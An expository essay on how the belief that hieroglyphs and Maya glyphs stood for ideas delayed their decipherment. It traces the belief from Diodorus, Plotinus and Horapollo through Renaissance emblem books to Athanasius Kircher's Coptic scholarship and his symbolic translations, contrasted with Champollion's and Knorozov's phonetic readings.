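# Mistaken theories of what a script is and how they delayed the decipherment of Egyptian and Maya writing

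## How Egyptian and Maya writing record language

Egyptian hieroglyphs, from the Nile valley, and Maya glyphs, from southern Mexico and northern Central America, are unrelated scripts. Both fell out of use, and for centuries nobody could read either. The French scholar Jean-François Champollion worked out the principle of the Egyptian script in the 1820s, but the Maya script was not deciphered until the second half of the twentieth century. Both turned out to record the words of a particular language in order, roughly as English spelling does, with some signs for whole words and many for sounds.

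Before the decipherments, most people who tried to read Egyptian and Maya writing thought the signs stood for ideas, so that a sufficiently learned person could understand an inscription without knowing the language of the people who carved it. That belief shaped much of the history of both decipherments. Seeing what it caused scholars to miss requires knowing how the scripts work, so this section first describes them as specialists now understand them.

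### Ideas, words and sounds

An ideogram is a sign that stands directly for an idea rather than for a word or sound of a particular language. The crossed-out cigarette on a wall is an ideogram. A Finn and a Spaniard both understand it, but they would read it aloud as different sentences, both equally correct. A logogram is a sign that stands for a word of a particular language. People confuse the two because a logogram can also be a picture. A drawing of the sun is an ideogram if it can be read in any language, but a logogram if it stands for a specific word, such as the English word "sun".

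The test is often inconclusive for a single sign in isolation. A lone "2" can be read as "two", "deux" or "kaksi", but "2nd" must be English, because the letters "nd" make sense only as the end of the word "second". The evidence therefore usually comes from what is written next to a sign and from how else the same sign is used.

The most telling of those jobs is the rebus, the use of a picture for a word that sounds like the name of the thing pictured. Beylage, in *The Writing System and Its Transliteration*, a chapter of a grammar of Middle Egyptian, gives the English example of a sun that stands for "son". This works in English and fails in French, where *soleil* and *fils* have nothing in common. A rebus is therefore good evidence that a script records a language, and it even gives a hint about which one. Egyptian scribes wrote the word "many" with a lizard because the two words had the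 same consonants. (A determined allegorist could still reply that lizards are numerous. Explanations of that kind are always available, which is part of the trouble.)

A phonogram is a sign that stands for a sound or a sequence of sounds; the letters of the alphabet are phonograms. A syllabary is a set of signs that each stand for a syllable, such as *ma* or *ki*. A determinative is an unpronounced sign that shows what kind of thing the accompanying word means. English has no real determinatives, though the capital letter that distinguishes the name "Mark" from the noun "mark" has a slightly similar function.

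Egyptian and Maya are both mixed scripts, meaning that they use both word signs and sound signs. Maya is more exactly a logosyllabic script, since its sound signs stand for syllables. Many books, old and new, use "ideographic" loosely for any sign whose value relates to its meaning, including logograms, so a scholar who calls some hieroglyphs ideographic may mean only that they stand for whole words. Beylage also uses the term loosely, but rejects the old assumption that Egyptian writing was ideographic as a whole.

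### The Egyptian house

The Egyptian sign for a house is a ground plan, a rectangle with a gap in one side. The word for "house" had the consonants *p* and *r*. Scribes did not write vowels, so the hieroglyphs do not show exactly how the word sounded. Egyptologists insert an artificial *e* and say "per". A short upright stroke beside the house sign marks it as a logogram, meaning that it stands for the word for what it depicts.

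The verb "go out" had the same two consonants (grammars write it *pri*, where the final letter marks a class of verbs). To write it, a scribe drew the house again, then a mouth, then a pair of walking legs. Here the house supplies only the sounds *p-r*. The mouth, the sign for *r*, repeats the *r* in *p-r* without adding a second one; Egyptologists call such a sign a phonetic complement. The legs are a determinative, a silent sign that indicates the word concerns movement.

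A house with legs beside it looks a lot like a picture of somebody leaving home, so a person who knew no Egyptian might guess "go out" from the picture and wrongly take this as proof that the signs are ideograms. Other words can't be guessed from their pictures. For example, scribes wrote the verb "to do" with an eye because the Egyptian words for "eye" and "do" shared the consonants *i* and *r*.

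The missing vowels are what make this reuse so easy. Beylage shows it with English words. Take pictures of a house, a tag and a pointing finger ("there"), throw away the vowels, and you have signs for *hs*, *tg* and *thr*. House and tag together then spell "hostage", and tag and finger spell "together". Egyptian used its pictures in this way for sequences of one, two or three consonants:

- One consonant: the mouth, *r*. There are about two dozen signs of this sort, and in principle they would have sufficed to write every word in the language. The Egyptians never wrote that way.
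- Two consonants: the house, *pr*, and the eye, *ir*.
- Three consonants: the sandal-strap, *ankh*, which writes "to live", and the sign *nfr*, "good". Scribes commonly added the signs for *f* and *r* after *nfr*, and the whole group still reads *nfr*.

Because Egyptian writing leaves out vowels, many words look alike, and readers rely largely on determinatives to tell them apart. The consonants of *ankh* mean a living person when followed by a seated man and a captive when followed by a bound man. Determinatives come last in a word, so they also show where it ends, which helps because the script has no spaces.

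That same sandal-strap sign shows how the facts could partly support a false theory. Signs for three consonants are mostly used within one family of words. *Ankh* appears in the words for "captive" (an enemy whom the army brought back alive), "grain" (which keeps one alive) and "swear" (by one's life), as Beylage explains. Anyone who took the sign to mean "life", without knowing its sound, would have been right fairly often.

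A hieroglyph can also have different functions in different words. Wiktionary's *𓉐* entry, which cites Alan Gardiner's standard grammar, lists the house sign as a logogram, as a phonogram for *pr* and as a determinative after words for buildings. Specialists sometimes disagree about a sign's function in a given word. The flamingo sign occurs in the words for "flamingo" and "red", which had the same consonants. Beylage classes the sign in "red" as a logogram, chosen because the bird is red. Researchers at the University of St Andrews class it as a phonogram there but acknowledge that this may be controversial. Such disagreements do not change how the word is read.

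The Egyptians also had cursive scripts, hieratic and, from the seventh century BC, demotic, whose signs come from hieroglyphs but often no longer look like them. Coptic, the last stage of the Egyptian language, is written in an alphabet of the twenty-four Greek letters and six more from demotic. Coptic spelling includes vowels, and it is one of the main guides to how the older words sounded.

### The Maya jaguar

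The Maya word for "jaguar" was *balam*, which many specialists now write as *bahlam* or *b'alam*. The *Maya Hieroglyph Dictionary* from FAMSI, a foundation for Mesoamerican studies, uses this word to show the choices a scribe had. By convention, transliterations use capitals for logograms and lowercase letters for syllabic signs.

| Spelling | What the scribe drew |
|---|---|
| BALAM | a jaguar's head, as a logogram |
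| BALAM-ma | the head, with the syllabic sign *ma* as a phonetic complement |
| ba-la-ma | three syllabic signs and no jaguar |

All three spellings stand for *balam*. Most Mayan words end in a consonant, but Maya syllabic signs stand for a consonant plus a vowel, or for a vowel alone. To write a final *m*, a scribe therefore had to use a sign such as *ma* or *mi*, and the reader dropped the vowel.

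Maya scribes could spell the same name or word in several ways. *Introduction to Maya Hieroglyphs* (Kettunen and Helmke 2025) gives spellings of a royal name ending in *Balam*, most of them from the city of Yaxchilan. One carved lintel there has the jaguar sign alone, another has the jaguar with *ma*, and a drawing at Najtunich spells the first half of the name in syllables as well. Common words could vary even more. FAMSI lists six spellings of *ahin*, "crocodile", one of which omits the final *n*. A reader who expects each sign to carry an idea would take these spellings for different messages. Recognizing them as the same name or word helps decipherment, because where an unknown sign replaces a known one, the value of the known sign can be used to read the unknown one. Kettunen and Helmke remark that such patterns stumped the early decipherers.

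In Maya writing, signs and values do not match one to one. Scribes needed to write about eighty syllables of Classic Mayan, the language of nearly all the inscriptions, and had about 200 syllabic signs for them, because many signs shared a value. A single sign could also be either the logogram for "stone", *tuun*, or the syllabic sign *ku*, and scribes usually added *ni* when they meant "stone". The words for "snake", "four" and "sky" were all pronounced *chan*, but each had its own sign.

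Determinatives are very common in Egyptian writing but rare in Maya. The usual Maya example is the frame around the signs for calendar days, but even that may not be one. Kettunen and Helmke report a proposal by the epigrapher Alfonso Lacadena that scribes meant the frame to be read aloud as *k'in*, "day".

The Maya script contains both a syllabary and a large stock of logograms, or signs for whole words. People do call the whole script a syllabary, but that is an overstatement. The Utah Museum of Fine Arts (2020) describes every Maya sign as a full syllable, but then correctly mentions signs for whole words, such as the jaguar's head.

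The clearest evidence that Maya glyphs record speech comes from grammar. On a panel from the city of Piedras Negras, one person addresses another with five syllabic signs, *a-wi-na-ke-na*, which spell *awinaken*, "I am your man". Here *a-* means "your", *winak* means "man" and *-en* means "I". A picture of a man could not show this prefix and suffix, which belong to one group of related languages. The inscriptions are in a language of the Ch'olan branch, and its closest living relative is Ch'orti', which people still speak near the ruins of Copan. Decipherment is still incomplete. Kettunen and Helmke estimate that specialists know the sound of around 80 percent of the signs and are sure of the meaning of around 60 percent.

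### Loss and recovery

Egyptians wrote hieroglyphs for some 3,500 years. Under the Greek dynasty that ruled Egypt from the late fourth century BC, and then under Rome, priests invented many new signs, and knowledge of the script became limited to them. When Egypt became Christian, the priesthoods died out and Coptic letters replaced hieroglyphs. The last dated hieroglyphic inscription, at the temple of Philae, is from AD 394.

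The Maya script was used for a shorter time than Egyptian writing. Most of the roughly 5,000 known texts come from the Classic period, AD 200 to 900, but the script was still in use when the Spanish arrived. Spanish clergy destroyed many of the bark-paper books, and four readable ones survive. In places beyond Spanish control, the script may have remained in use into the seventeenth century.

| | Egyptian | Maya |
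|---|---|---|
| First texts | about 3200 BC | third century BC |
| Last texts | AD 394 (hieroglyphic), 452 (demotic) | around the Spanish conquest, perhaps later |
| Main aid to decipherment | Rosetta Stone, found in 1799, with one text in hieroglyphs, demotic and Greek | the Spanish bishop Diego de Landa's list of signs, written about 1566, published in 1864 |
| Partial successes | Athanasius Kircher, mid-1600s; Thomas Young, 1810s | Léon de Rosny, 1876; Ernst Förstemann, late 1800s (calendar) |
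| Breakthrough | Champollion, 1822 | Yuri Knorozov, early 1950s (sounds); Tatiana Proskouriakoff, 1960 (historical content) |
| Results widely visible | connected translation by the 1850s | from the 1970s |

The Egyptian and Mayan languages outlived their scripts. People spoke Coptic for many centuries after hieroglyphs fell out of use, and the Coptic Church kept it in its services after that. About six million people speak some thirty Mayan languages today. If the signs stood for ideas, these languages would not help decipher them. Kettunen and Helmke accuse most Mayanists before Knorozov of "a type of scientific myopia" for never trying to use a modern Mayan language to read the glyphs.

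Champollion announced his decipherment twenty-three years after the discovery of the Rosetta Stone, while Knorozov's first readings came nearly ninety years after the publication of Landa's list. The comparison is not quite fair, because Landa's list is a much poorer aid than the Stone. But de Rosny had already concluded in 1876 that Maya writing combined word signs with sound signs, and the leading scholars of the next seventy years did not pursue this idea.

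## Hieroglyphs as symbols: Greek writers, Horapollo and the Renaissance

Greek and Roman authors wrote about hieroglyphs from the fifth century BC onwards, while Egyptian scribes were still carving them. According to *Reading the Rosetta Stone*, none of these authors could read them. They left behind the symbolic theory, the view that hieroglyphs express ideas through images and do not record speech. It combines three claims: that every sign is a picture of a thing, that the picture conveys an idea through some quality of that thing rather than through a word, and that priests kept the skill of reading to themselves.

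Greek writers were right that hieroglyphs are pictures, and that knowledge of them shrank to the temples under Greek and Roman rule. Their mistake was to claim that the signs expressed ideas rather than sounds, which nobody could check by looking at the inscriptions.

### From metaphor to divine insight

The fullest early statement of the view that hieroglyphs are symbols comes from Diodorus, a Greek historian from Sicily who wrote in the mid-first century BC. In the translation that Harland (2024) gives in *Ethiopians*, Diodorus observes that the signs have the shapes of animals, parts of the body and tools. He says that they work through the significance of these objects and a figurative meaning that the reader has memorized, not by joining syllables. For him, a hawk means anything that happens swiftly, because it is about the swiftest of birds. A crocodile means evil, an open right hand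 means earning a living, and a closed left hand means guarding one's property.

Diodorus explains how a picture conveys an idea, but not how a row of ideas forms a sentence. He writes only that after long practice people read everything from habit. He is also a source for the claim that priests learned the sacred script from their fathers and kept it secret, while everyone in Egypt learned the common one. He had visited Egypt and talked with many priests, so his account had some basis.

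In the third century AD the philosopher Plotinus turned the description into praise. He founded Neoplatonism, a revival of the philosophy of Plato, who had taught that the things we perceive owe their qualities to Forms, patterns that only the mind can grasp. *Egyptian Hieroglyphs in Classical Works, between Pride and Prejudice* explains that, on Plato's view, a written word is a copy of a copy, far removed from the Form. Plotinus thought the Egyptian sages had found a more direct way to express the Forms. In his account, they avoided letters, which imitate sounds and unfold into sentences, and drew images, each of which was a whole piece of knowledge that the mind took in at once. Plotinus does not read any hieroglyphs in this passage, but uses them as an example of knowledge that does not proceed step by step.

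Iamblichus, a later Neoplatonist, did interpret particular images. He took the mud of the Nile to mean the nourishing element in nature, the lotus to mean an intellectual reign in the highest heaven, and a man in a boat to mean the power that governs the world. He urged his reader to let go of whatever came from imagination and hearing, and therefore of sound, and to rise to the truth behind the symbol. Thuault finds real Egyptian beliefs in the background, namely that the flood brought fertility, that the lotus stood for rebirth, and that the dead king sailed across the sky. But these are themes of Egyptian religious art, and a person can understand them without being able to read the inscription alongside.

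### Hints of sound in Plutarch and Clement

A few ancient authors came close to recognising that some hieroglyphs were phonetic. Plutarch, writing around AD 100, mentions twenty-five Egyptian letters, though it is unclear which script he means. He also reports that the Egyptians wrote the name of the god Osiris with an eye and a sceptre, and that some people derived the name from *os*, "many", and *iri*, "eye". The eye is part of the usual spelling of Osiris, where it supplies the sounds *i-r*, as it does in the verb "to do". Plutarch knew the picture and a good approximation of its sound, but he used them to explain the god's nature.

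Thuault also cites a passage in which Plutarch laughs at a companion for reading the image of a child on a lotus as a symbol of the sunrise. Plutarch might have doubted such symbolic readings, but Thuault concedes that he may have been laughing at the Egyptians instead.

Clement of Alexandria, a Christian theologian of about AD 200, got further by distinguishing several Egyptian scripts and separating the phonetic signs in hieroglyphic from the symbolic ones. He divided the symbolic signs into those that imitate a thing, those that use a figure of speech, and those that are allegories. Thuault considers this largely correct and illustrates the figures of speech with the vulture that means "mother". That example is doubtful, because the words for "vulture" and "mother" sounded alike, which makes the vulture a rebus. Clement also explained a fish as a sign of hatred. This is close to the truth,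 since scribes sometimes put a fish as the determinative after the word for "abomination". But he gave no sound values, so a reader who believed him still had nothing to test on an inscription.

Ancient literature also preserved evidence against reading hieroglyphs as symbols. The fourth-century historian Ammianus Marcellinus, in *Res Gestae* (translated by Rolfe, 1935), attributed the carvings on an obelisk to "primeval wisdom" and explained that a bee means a king because a ruler needs both gentleness and a sting. Yet he also copied out another writer's Greek translation of an obelisk text, which is ordinary royal boasting. Winand (2022), in *Le Moyen Âge chrétien et la tradition orientale*, notes that one line, which says the king has filled the temple of the phoenix with good things, closely matches the hieroglyphs. The translation was too loose to show how the signs worked, but it should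 have made readers wonder whether the signs taught philosophy.

### Horapollo and the goose

The *Hieroglyphica* is the only long ancient treatise on hieroglyphs to survive. It is attributed to Horapollo and presented as a Greek translation, by an otherwise unknown Philippus, of an Egyptian original. A tenth-century Byzantine encyclopedia lists two men called Horapollo, a grammarian of the first half of the fifth century and his grandson, who taught in Alexandria late in the same century. Either could be the author. Modern scholars date the book to the fourth or fifth century, around or soon after the time of the last hieroglyphic inscription.

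A story about the destruction of the temple of Serapis in Alexandria in 391 gives some idea of what people still knew about hieroglyphs. Church historians relate that when a Christian crowd wrecked the temple, pagans there explained a cross-shaped hieroglyph as "life to come". Winand remarks that this took no special learning, since the sign was the *ankh*, one of the most common hieroglyphs.

The *Hieroglyphica* has 189 short chapters in two books. A typical chapter gives an idea, the picture that stands for it, and the reason for the choice. According to one chapter, the Egyptians write the moonrise by drawing a baboon standing with its paws raised, because baboons greet the moon that way.

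According to Horapollo, the Egyptians drew a goose to write "son" because geese love their young more than other animals do. Egyptian scribes did write "son" with this bird, but not for that reason. They used it as a rebus, because the words for the bird and for "son" had the same two consonants, an *s* and a sound that Egyptologists now pronounce as *a*.

If scribes chose the goose for its parental love, another devoted animal would do just as well, and the goose ought to appear in passages about devotion. If they chose it for its sound, the sign should behave as the spoken word does, including its endings. Scribes did write "daughter" with the goose and the sign for *t*, the Egyptian feminine ending, which no fact about geese explains. But Horapollo lists his signs one at a time and never shows a phrase, so his readers could not make this comparison, and the correct meaning he gave made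 his reason for it seem correct too.

Other signs follow the same pattern. Leal's doctoral thesis, *The invention of hieroglyphs* (2014), examines Horapollo's claim that the falcon means "above".

| Sign and meaning | Ancient explanation | Why scribes used it |
|---|---|---|
| goose, "son" | geese love their young | the two words shared their consonants |
| falcon, "above" | the falcon alone flies straight up | the name of the falcon god Horus and the word for "above" shared *h* and *r* |
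| bee, "king" | rulers need gentleness and a sting | the bee writes the royal title *bity*, "king of Lower Egypt" |

Champollion checked Horapollo's meanings in 1824, two years after his breakthrough. Quack (2025), in a review of the essay collection *Ägypten übersetzen*, reports that of seventy signs in Horapollo, Champollion had found thirty in Egyptian texts, and only thirteen of those seemed to have the meaning that Horapollo gave. Leal sorted the signs in the first hundred chapters by authenticity and counted 107 attested hieroglyphs, 49 conjectural ones and 16 without any attestation. These figures are not directly comparable with Champollion's, because he was testing meanings. Leal leaves out the last eighty-nine chapters, which consist mostly of Greek animal lore and are probably a later addition.

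So the book contains real knowledge, and some of it seems to go back to Egyptian scribes who explained their own signs. A papyrus known as Carlsberg 7 is an Egyptian handbook of hieroglyphs in alphabetical order, an order that makes sense only to people who know how the signs sound. In its entry on the ibis, as Leal presents it, the scribe connects the bird's name with a similar-sounding phrase, "a heart descends", and then with Thoth, the ibis god, who was the heart of the sun god. The pun and the myth belong together. A Greek reader who knew no Egyptian would get only the myth, which is roughly what Horapollo's readers got. (Perhaps Diodorus heard explanations like this from his priests, though nobody can show that he did.)

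Scholars dispute how much of this can be proved. Leal argued in a later essay that Horapollo's chapters alliterate when translated back into Egyptian, which would point to an Egyptian literary source. Quack sympathizes with the aim but thinks Leal chose the wrong Egyptian words. Horapollo connects the ibis with the heart, and the word he needs is *ib*, which scribes did sometimes write with an ibis. Leal used a different word for "heart", and the alliteration depends on it. Quack also thinks that some Egyptologists already accept what Leal is trying to prove. The objection therefore weakens one argument for Egyptian learning in the book, but the ibis spelling is itself rather good evidence for it.

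### Sound values in medieval Arabic books

Some medieval Arabic authors accepted that hieroglyphs could stand for sounds, which European scholars would not do for centuries. The best known is Ibn Wahshiyya, of the ninth and tenth centuries, whose name appears on a treatise about ancient alphabets, though Winand reports that recent scholars doubt he wrote it. One part of the treatise lists signs with their meanings. The first seven signs look Egyptian, and their meanings are traditional epithets of God. Another part matches 38 characters, most of them recognizable hieroglyphs, with Arabic letters.

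Winand finds one correct value among them, a *p*, and attributes it to luck. He points out that correct values should allow a person to read words, and the treatise contains no such reading. Its author then describes picture-symbols much as Horapollo does. He claims that the Egyptians represented a poisoned man by drawing a figure with the head of a crab or a scarab and a cup in front of it. The accompanying signs, which he copies, spell "prophet of Amun", a priest's title.

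Abu al-Qasim al-Iraqi, an alchemist of the thirteenth or fourteenth century, also gave sound values to several hieroglyphs. He copied an inscribed slab of the pharaoh Amenemhat II well enough for modern scholars to reconstruct it. The slab now seems to be lost, so his drawing is the only record of it. But he thought the slab showed an alchemical process, with the colours of the birds marking the stages.

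The Egyptologist Okasha El-Daly has argued that both men identified many signs correctly. When he began a degree in Egyptology in Cairo in 1975, he found no reference to medieval Arabic sources, according to AramcoWorld's *Arab Translators of Egypt's Hieroglyphs*. Tara Stephan, who studies the medieval Islamic world, thinks he greatly overrates Ibn Wahshiyya's accuracy. Winand is harsher about his book, though he admits that nobody has yet published a systematic study of the Arabic tradition. Quack observes that the ancient descriptions of Egyptian scripts, some of which reached Arabic scholars, did not enable them to read even one word correctly, and that Europeans before the nineteenth century did no better with hieroglyphic inscriptions. The critics seem to be right about accuracy, because a table of values that never yields a word is hard to tell from guesswork, but the principle that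 a hieroglyph can have a sound was correct.

### Horapollo in Renaissance Europe

The *Hieroglyphica* became known in western Europe when the Florentine traveller Cristoforo Buondelmonti found a copy on the Greek island of Andros. The find is usually dated to 1419, but some accounts give about 1422, which may be when the manuscript reached Florence, where it still is. The manuscript is a paper codex copied in the fourteenth century, as Drimmer notes, so an old suggestion that the Greek text dates from the fifteenth must be wrong.

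The Florentine scholar Poggio Bracciolini had recovered the main manuscript of Ammianus in 1417. Within a few years, Italian scholars had two ancient authorities who agreed that hieroglyphs were symbols, and Plotinus supplied a philosophical reason. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because these authors drew on a common tradition. Poggio realized that the obelisks in Rome carried hieroglyphic texts, but neither he nor his friends tried to decipher them.

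The architect Leon Battista Alberti gave perhaps the best argument for the symbolic theory in 1452. People kept finding Etruscan inscriptions in letters that looked rather like Greek or Latin, but nobody understood them because the language was lost. Alberti wrote that the Egyptians had claimed every alphabet would end this way, whereas experts anywhere could understand Egyptian writing. He was right that alphabetic texts can become unintelligible when their language is lost, but nobody could read hieroglyphs at the time either.

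Artists began to compose new hieroglyphs before Horapollo was in print. The *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, a Venetian romance of 1499, contains picture inscriptions with a moral, one of which urges the reader to make generous offerings to the God of Nature. The Venetian printer Aldus Manutius published the Greek text of Horapollo in 1505, and a Latin translation followed in 1517. Albrecht Dürer illustrated Horapollo's first book. He and the scholar Willibald Pirckheimer also made a "hieroglyphic" tribute to the emperor Maximilian I that shows him seated among symbolic animals.

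This fashion made the real script harder to study. The classicist Anja Wolkenhauer, whose essay Quack summarizes, stresses that scholars of the period saw genuine inscriptions alongside imitations and had no way to tell them apart. Giovanni Nanni, who wanted to glorify his home town of Viterbo, took a medieval carving in its cathedral for a hieroglyphic inscription of Osiris and used Diodorus to interpret it. A collection of hieroglyphs printed in 1610 included a Roman temple frieze.

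The most popular offshoot was the emblem book, which began with Andrea Alciato's collection of 1531. An emblem consists of a motto, a picture and a short poem that explains how they fit together. Alciato put a sea god inside a snake biting its own tail, a figure from Horapollo, to represent the immortality that writers win. Leal traces another case in Guillaume de La Perrière's *Morosophie*, a French emblem book of 1553. It shows a heart hanging from a windpipe, which according to Horapollo means the mouth of a good man. The image comes from the real hieroglyph *nfr*, "good", so the sign still had roughly the same meaning when it reached French readers, although its sound had been lost.

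Emblems are a fair test of the theory because their makers were trying to express ideas through pictures. They still added a motto and a poem, without which few readers would guess that a snake and a sea god stood for literary fame. Pierio Valeriano's *Hieroglyphica* of 1556, in fifty-eight books, gives many meanings for a single image, and the lion alone takes up much of the first book. With so many meanings to choose from, a reader could justify almost any interpretation of an inscription.

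Valeriano studied at least one ancient object, a bronze tablet in Egyptian style. Leal shows that Valeriano mistook a royal crown on it for the head of a basilisk (a mythical serpent) and a cobra's head for a falcon's. A traveller whose report dates from 1589 was more careful and, according to Quack, copied hieroglyphs in Egypt purely from observation.

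## Athanasius Kircher: sound work on Coptic, baseless translations of hieroglyphs

Athanasius Kircher (about 1602–1680) was a German Jesuit who taught at his order's college in Rome from the 1630s and wrote on many subjects, including magnetism, music, the plague and China. He first saw hieroglyphs in 1628, in a collection of 1610, apparently the one with the Roman temple frieze. His 1636 and 1643 books on Egypt made it possible for Europeans to learn Coptic. In those from 1650 onwards, he translated hieroglyphic inscriptions into Latin, but the translations are wrong throughout.

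### The Coptic books

Rowland explains in *Athanasius Kircher and the Egyptian Oedipus* that the Vatican Library had been collecting Coptic manuscripts for centuries, but almost nobody in Rome could read them because Europe had no grammar or dictionary of the language. The traveller Pietro della Valle brought back manuscripts that filled this gap. Among them, the Egyptologist Horst Beinlich counts five grammars and two word lists in *Athanasius Kircher und die Kenntnis vom Alten Ägypten*, all for the northern dialect of Coptic. Their explanations were in Arabic, which had long been the everyday language of Egypt's Christians.

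The Arabist Thomas Obicini was going to publish this material, but he died in 1632. Accounts differ on how it came to the Jesuit Kircher. According to Beinlich, the French scholar Nicolas-Claude Fabri de Peiresc thought Kircher was the right man. Marestaing (1908) reports in *Le Père Kircher* that Peiresc wanted it to go to the linguist Claude Saumaise, who also learned Coptic and tried to explain ancient Egyptian words with it, but that della Valle preferred Kircher.

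Kircher published *Prodromus Coptus* ("The Coptic Forerunner") in 1636. It was the first book on Coptic and its grammar in a European language. It contained a Latin translation of part of an Arabic grammar of Coptic, and ended with the Lord's Prayer and the Hail Mary in Coptic. *Lingua Aegyptiaca restituta* ("The Egyptian Language Restored") followed in 1643 with the complete translation of the grammar, a vocabulary and many corrections to the first book.

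In these books Kircher also argued that Coptic was a late form of the pharaohs' language. Rowland places him among the very first scholars to say so. He was right, and Beinlich thinks nobody could have deciphered hieroglyphs without knowing this. Champollion prepared by learning Coptic, partly from Kircher's work. If Coptic descends from Egyptian, an inscription ought to contain older forms of Coptic words. Kircher did not look for them because he did not think inscriptions consisted of words.

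He was much less reliable on the Coptic alphabet. He believed that it was older than the Greek one and that the Greeks had taken their letters from it, whereas the borrowing went the other way. (Marestaing gives "Coptic is derived from Greek" as one of the two main ideas of the 1636 book. That is hard to square with Beinlich's account, which the Italian writer Umberto Eco supports.)

### The sign for water

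Kircher supposed that the Egyptians had used two scripts, hieroglyphs for wisdom and Coptic letters for practical business, and that every Coptic letter had begun as a hieroglyph. He found hardly any of these original hieroglyphs on the monuments, so he constructed about twenty with the help of Horapollo. In one, an ibis with its beak between its legs formed the shape of an A. Since A is the first letter of *Agathos Daimon*, the "good spirit" worshipped in Alexandria, he took the sign to stand for that spirit as well as for the sound.

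He derived the letter M in the same way, from the wavy line that depicts water. The Coptic word for water, *mōou*, begins with *m*, which convinced him he was right. Some scholars have therefore credited him with the first correct reading of a hieroglyph. Beinlich disagrees. A single wavy line stands for *n*, and Champollion found it used that way in the name of Alexander. Beinlich thinks Kircher looked for a Coptic word for water because the line happened to resemble the letter M. The objection is sound, though Kircher did connect a picture with the right word. The Egyptian word for water was *mw*, which scribes wrote with three wavy lines.

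Kircher's reasoning was better than his result. In *Letter to M. Dacier*, which announced his breakthrough in 1822, Champollion explained the sign for *r* in nearly the same way, as a picture of a mouth, for which the Egyptian word was *ro*. Kircher had this principle and the Coptic vocabulary to try it on other signs, but he used it only to explain where alphabets come from. According to Eco's *The Search for the Perfect Language* (1995), in a passage reproduced in Samizdat's *Eco*, Kircher thought that only later civilizations had linked images to sounds. When he found a link between a hieroglyph and a sound, he credited it to the Coptic alphabet and gave the hieroglyph itself only a symbolic meaning, in this case "water".

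### The emperor on the obelisk

In about 1647 Pope Innocent X decided to put up a broken obelisk on the Piazza Navona in Rome, in front of his family's palace. It had belonged to the emperor Domitian (ruled AD 81 to 96). Kircher had to oversee the fragments and explain the inscriptions. Some pieces were still missing, and by his own account the antiquities dealers who held them challenged him to predict what was on them. He succeeded, and people were amazed. His success looked like proof that he could read hieroglyphs, but Beinlich points out that he only needed to notice which sequences of signs recurred.

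Kircher published *Obeliscus Pamphilius*, his book on this obelisk, in 1650. The four volumes of *Oedipus Aegyptiacus*, dated 1652 to 1654, covered nearly every hieroglyphic inscription that Europeans knew. To translate an inscription, Kircher replaced each sign with its symbolic value, which gave him a row of nouns. He then added verbs and adjusted the wording until he had a sentence.

One cartouche on the obelisk contains seven signs that spell *autokrator*, the Greek title of the Roman emperors, by sound alone (*a-u-t-k-r-t-r*). Kircher translated them to mean that Osiris is the author of fertility and of all plant growth, and that the holy Mophta draws his generative power from heaven into his kingdom. The Latin is on page 557 of Kircher's book, and *Zu Adolf Ermans Kritik an Athanasius Kircher* (Beinlich, 2020) prints it in full.

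Parts of this are easy to trace. Kircher seems to have got Osiris from a bird, since he often confused bird signs. He always read a mouth as "heaven", and he read the lion at the end as Mophta, a name he had worked out for lion-shaped beings.

Many readers know Kircher's translation of the seven signs from Eco, who took it from Kircher's book. In the English edition of Eco, the power of Osiris carries Mophta down from heaven, whereas in Kircher's Latin, Mophta pulls the power down. Eco took the correct reading from page 29 of Champollion's letter. Champollion read the seven signs as AOTKRTL, "emperor", and found "Caesar Domitian Augustus" in the accompanying signs.

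Champollion had obtained the sound values from other names. The lion sign occurs in both "Ptolemy" and "Cleopatra" where the Greek has an *l*, and the mouth sign occurs in "Cleopatra" where the Greek has an *r*. Egyptian scribes did not keep the two sounds strictly apart, so the lion could also stand for the *r* at the end of *autokrator*. In the surname of one of the Ptolemies, Champollion found "Alexander" written with an *r* in place of the *l*.

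Other monuments spell the same title differently. In an older account of the decipherment on the website Sacred Texts, the known values give A, then an unknown sign, then TAKRTR. The word can only be *autokrator*, so the unknown sign must be *u*.

Beinlich noticed that two popular German books on Kircher print his sentence next to spellings of the title that Kircher never saw. These spellings end in a mouth and have no lion, so they accidentally test his rules against Champollion's. Under Kircher's rules, the translation would have to lose Mophta and gain a second "heaven", while under Champollion's the signs still spell the word for "emperor".

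### Why a reading could not fail

Adolf Erman, a leading Egyptologist, dismissed Kircher's translations in 1912 as free fantasy, and many later writers have repeated the charge that he made them up as he went along. It is unfair. Beinlich shows that Kircher's signs had fairly regular symbolic values, which anyone who knows the system can find again in one translation after another. His own example is a formula that introduces the speech of a god, "words to be spoken by Osiris":

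| Sign | Use in the Egyptian phrase | Kircher's value |
|---|---|---|
| snake | "words to be spoken", with the staff | life |
| staff | "words to be spoken", with the snake | a club, so "overcoming" |
| reed leaf | "by", with the water line | Typhon, the enemy of Osiris |
| water line | "by", with the reed leaf | moisture |
| eye | "Osiris", with the throne | vigilance |
| sign for a god | determinative | Anubis |
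| throne | "Osiris", with the eye | an altar, so "sacrifice" |

Kircher combined these seven values into a sentence about the life of things after the defeat of Typhon, the moisture of nature, the vigilance of Anubis and the sacrifices that came before. Erman quoted the sentence without the sacrifices or Kircher's reasons for each value, which made it look sillier than it was.

Nothing outside Kircher's own reasoning fixed the values he gave the signs. He took some from the shape of a letter, some from Horapollo and some, such as reading an eye as vigilance, from what seemed obvious. He could also relate the nouns as he liked. A snake beside a water line could be "water of life" or "life of water", depending on the neighbouring signs. In a book of 1676 he translated several columns that seem to open with much the same formula, but he attributed the vigilance to Osiris in one and to Anubis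 in the next.

A proposed sound value is much easier to disprove than a symbolic meaning. If the lion is not an *l*, the readings of "Ptolemy" and "Cleopatra" both fail. Champollion held that his values would be beyond dispute if they gave easy readings of further names. Kircher also repeatedly read the mouth sign as "heaven", but a sentence about gods nearly always has room for heaven, so his consistency did not test the reading.

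His method produced sentences even when he misread the inscription. He did not know in which direction hieroglyphs run. On a stone slab with a prayer to the god Nefertem, he started from the wrong end and mistook two tall feathers, part of a picture, for two basins of Nile water. The inscription begins with praise for the god. The values Kircher gave the signs, as Marestaing worked them out, instead produce a sentence in which a priest prays for the Nile flood to recede and the sun to shine again.

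He also relied heavily on the *Mensa Isiaca*, a bronze tabletop that a Roman craftsman had inlaid with Egyptian designs. Rowland describes its hieroglyphs as pure decoration, an ancient Roman's idea of what Egyptian writing looked like. Kircher had no way to discover this, because he could assign symbolic values to meaningless signs as easily as to real hieroglyphs.

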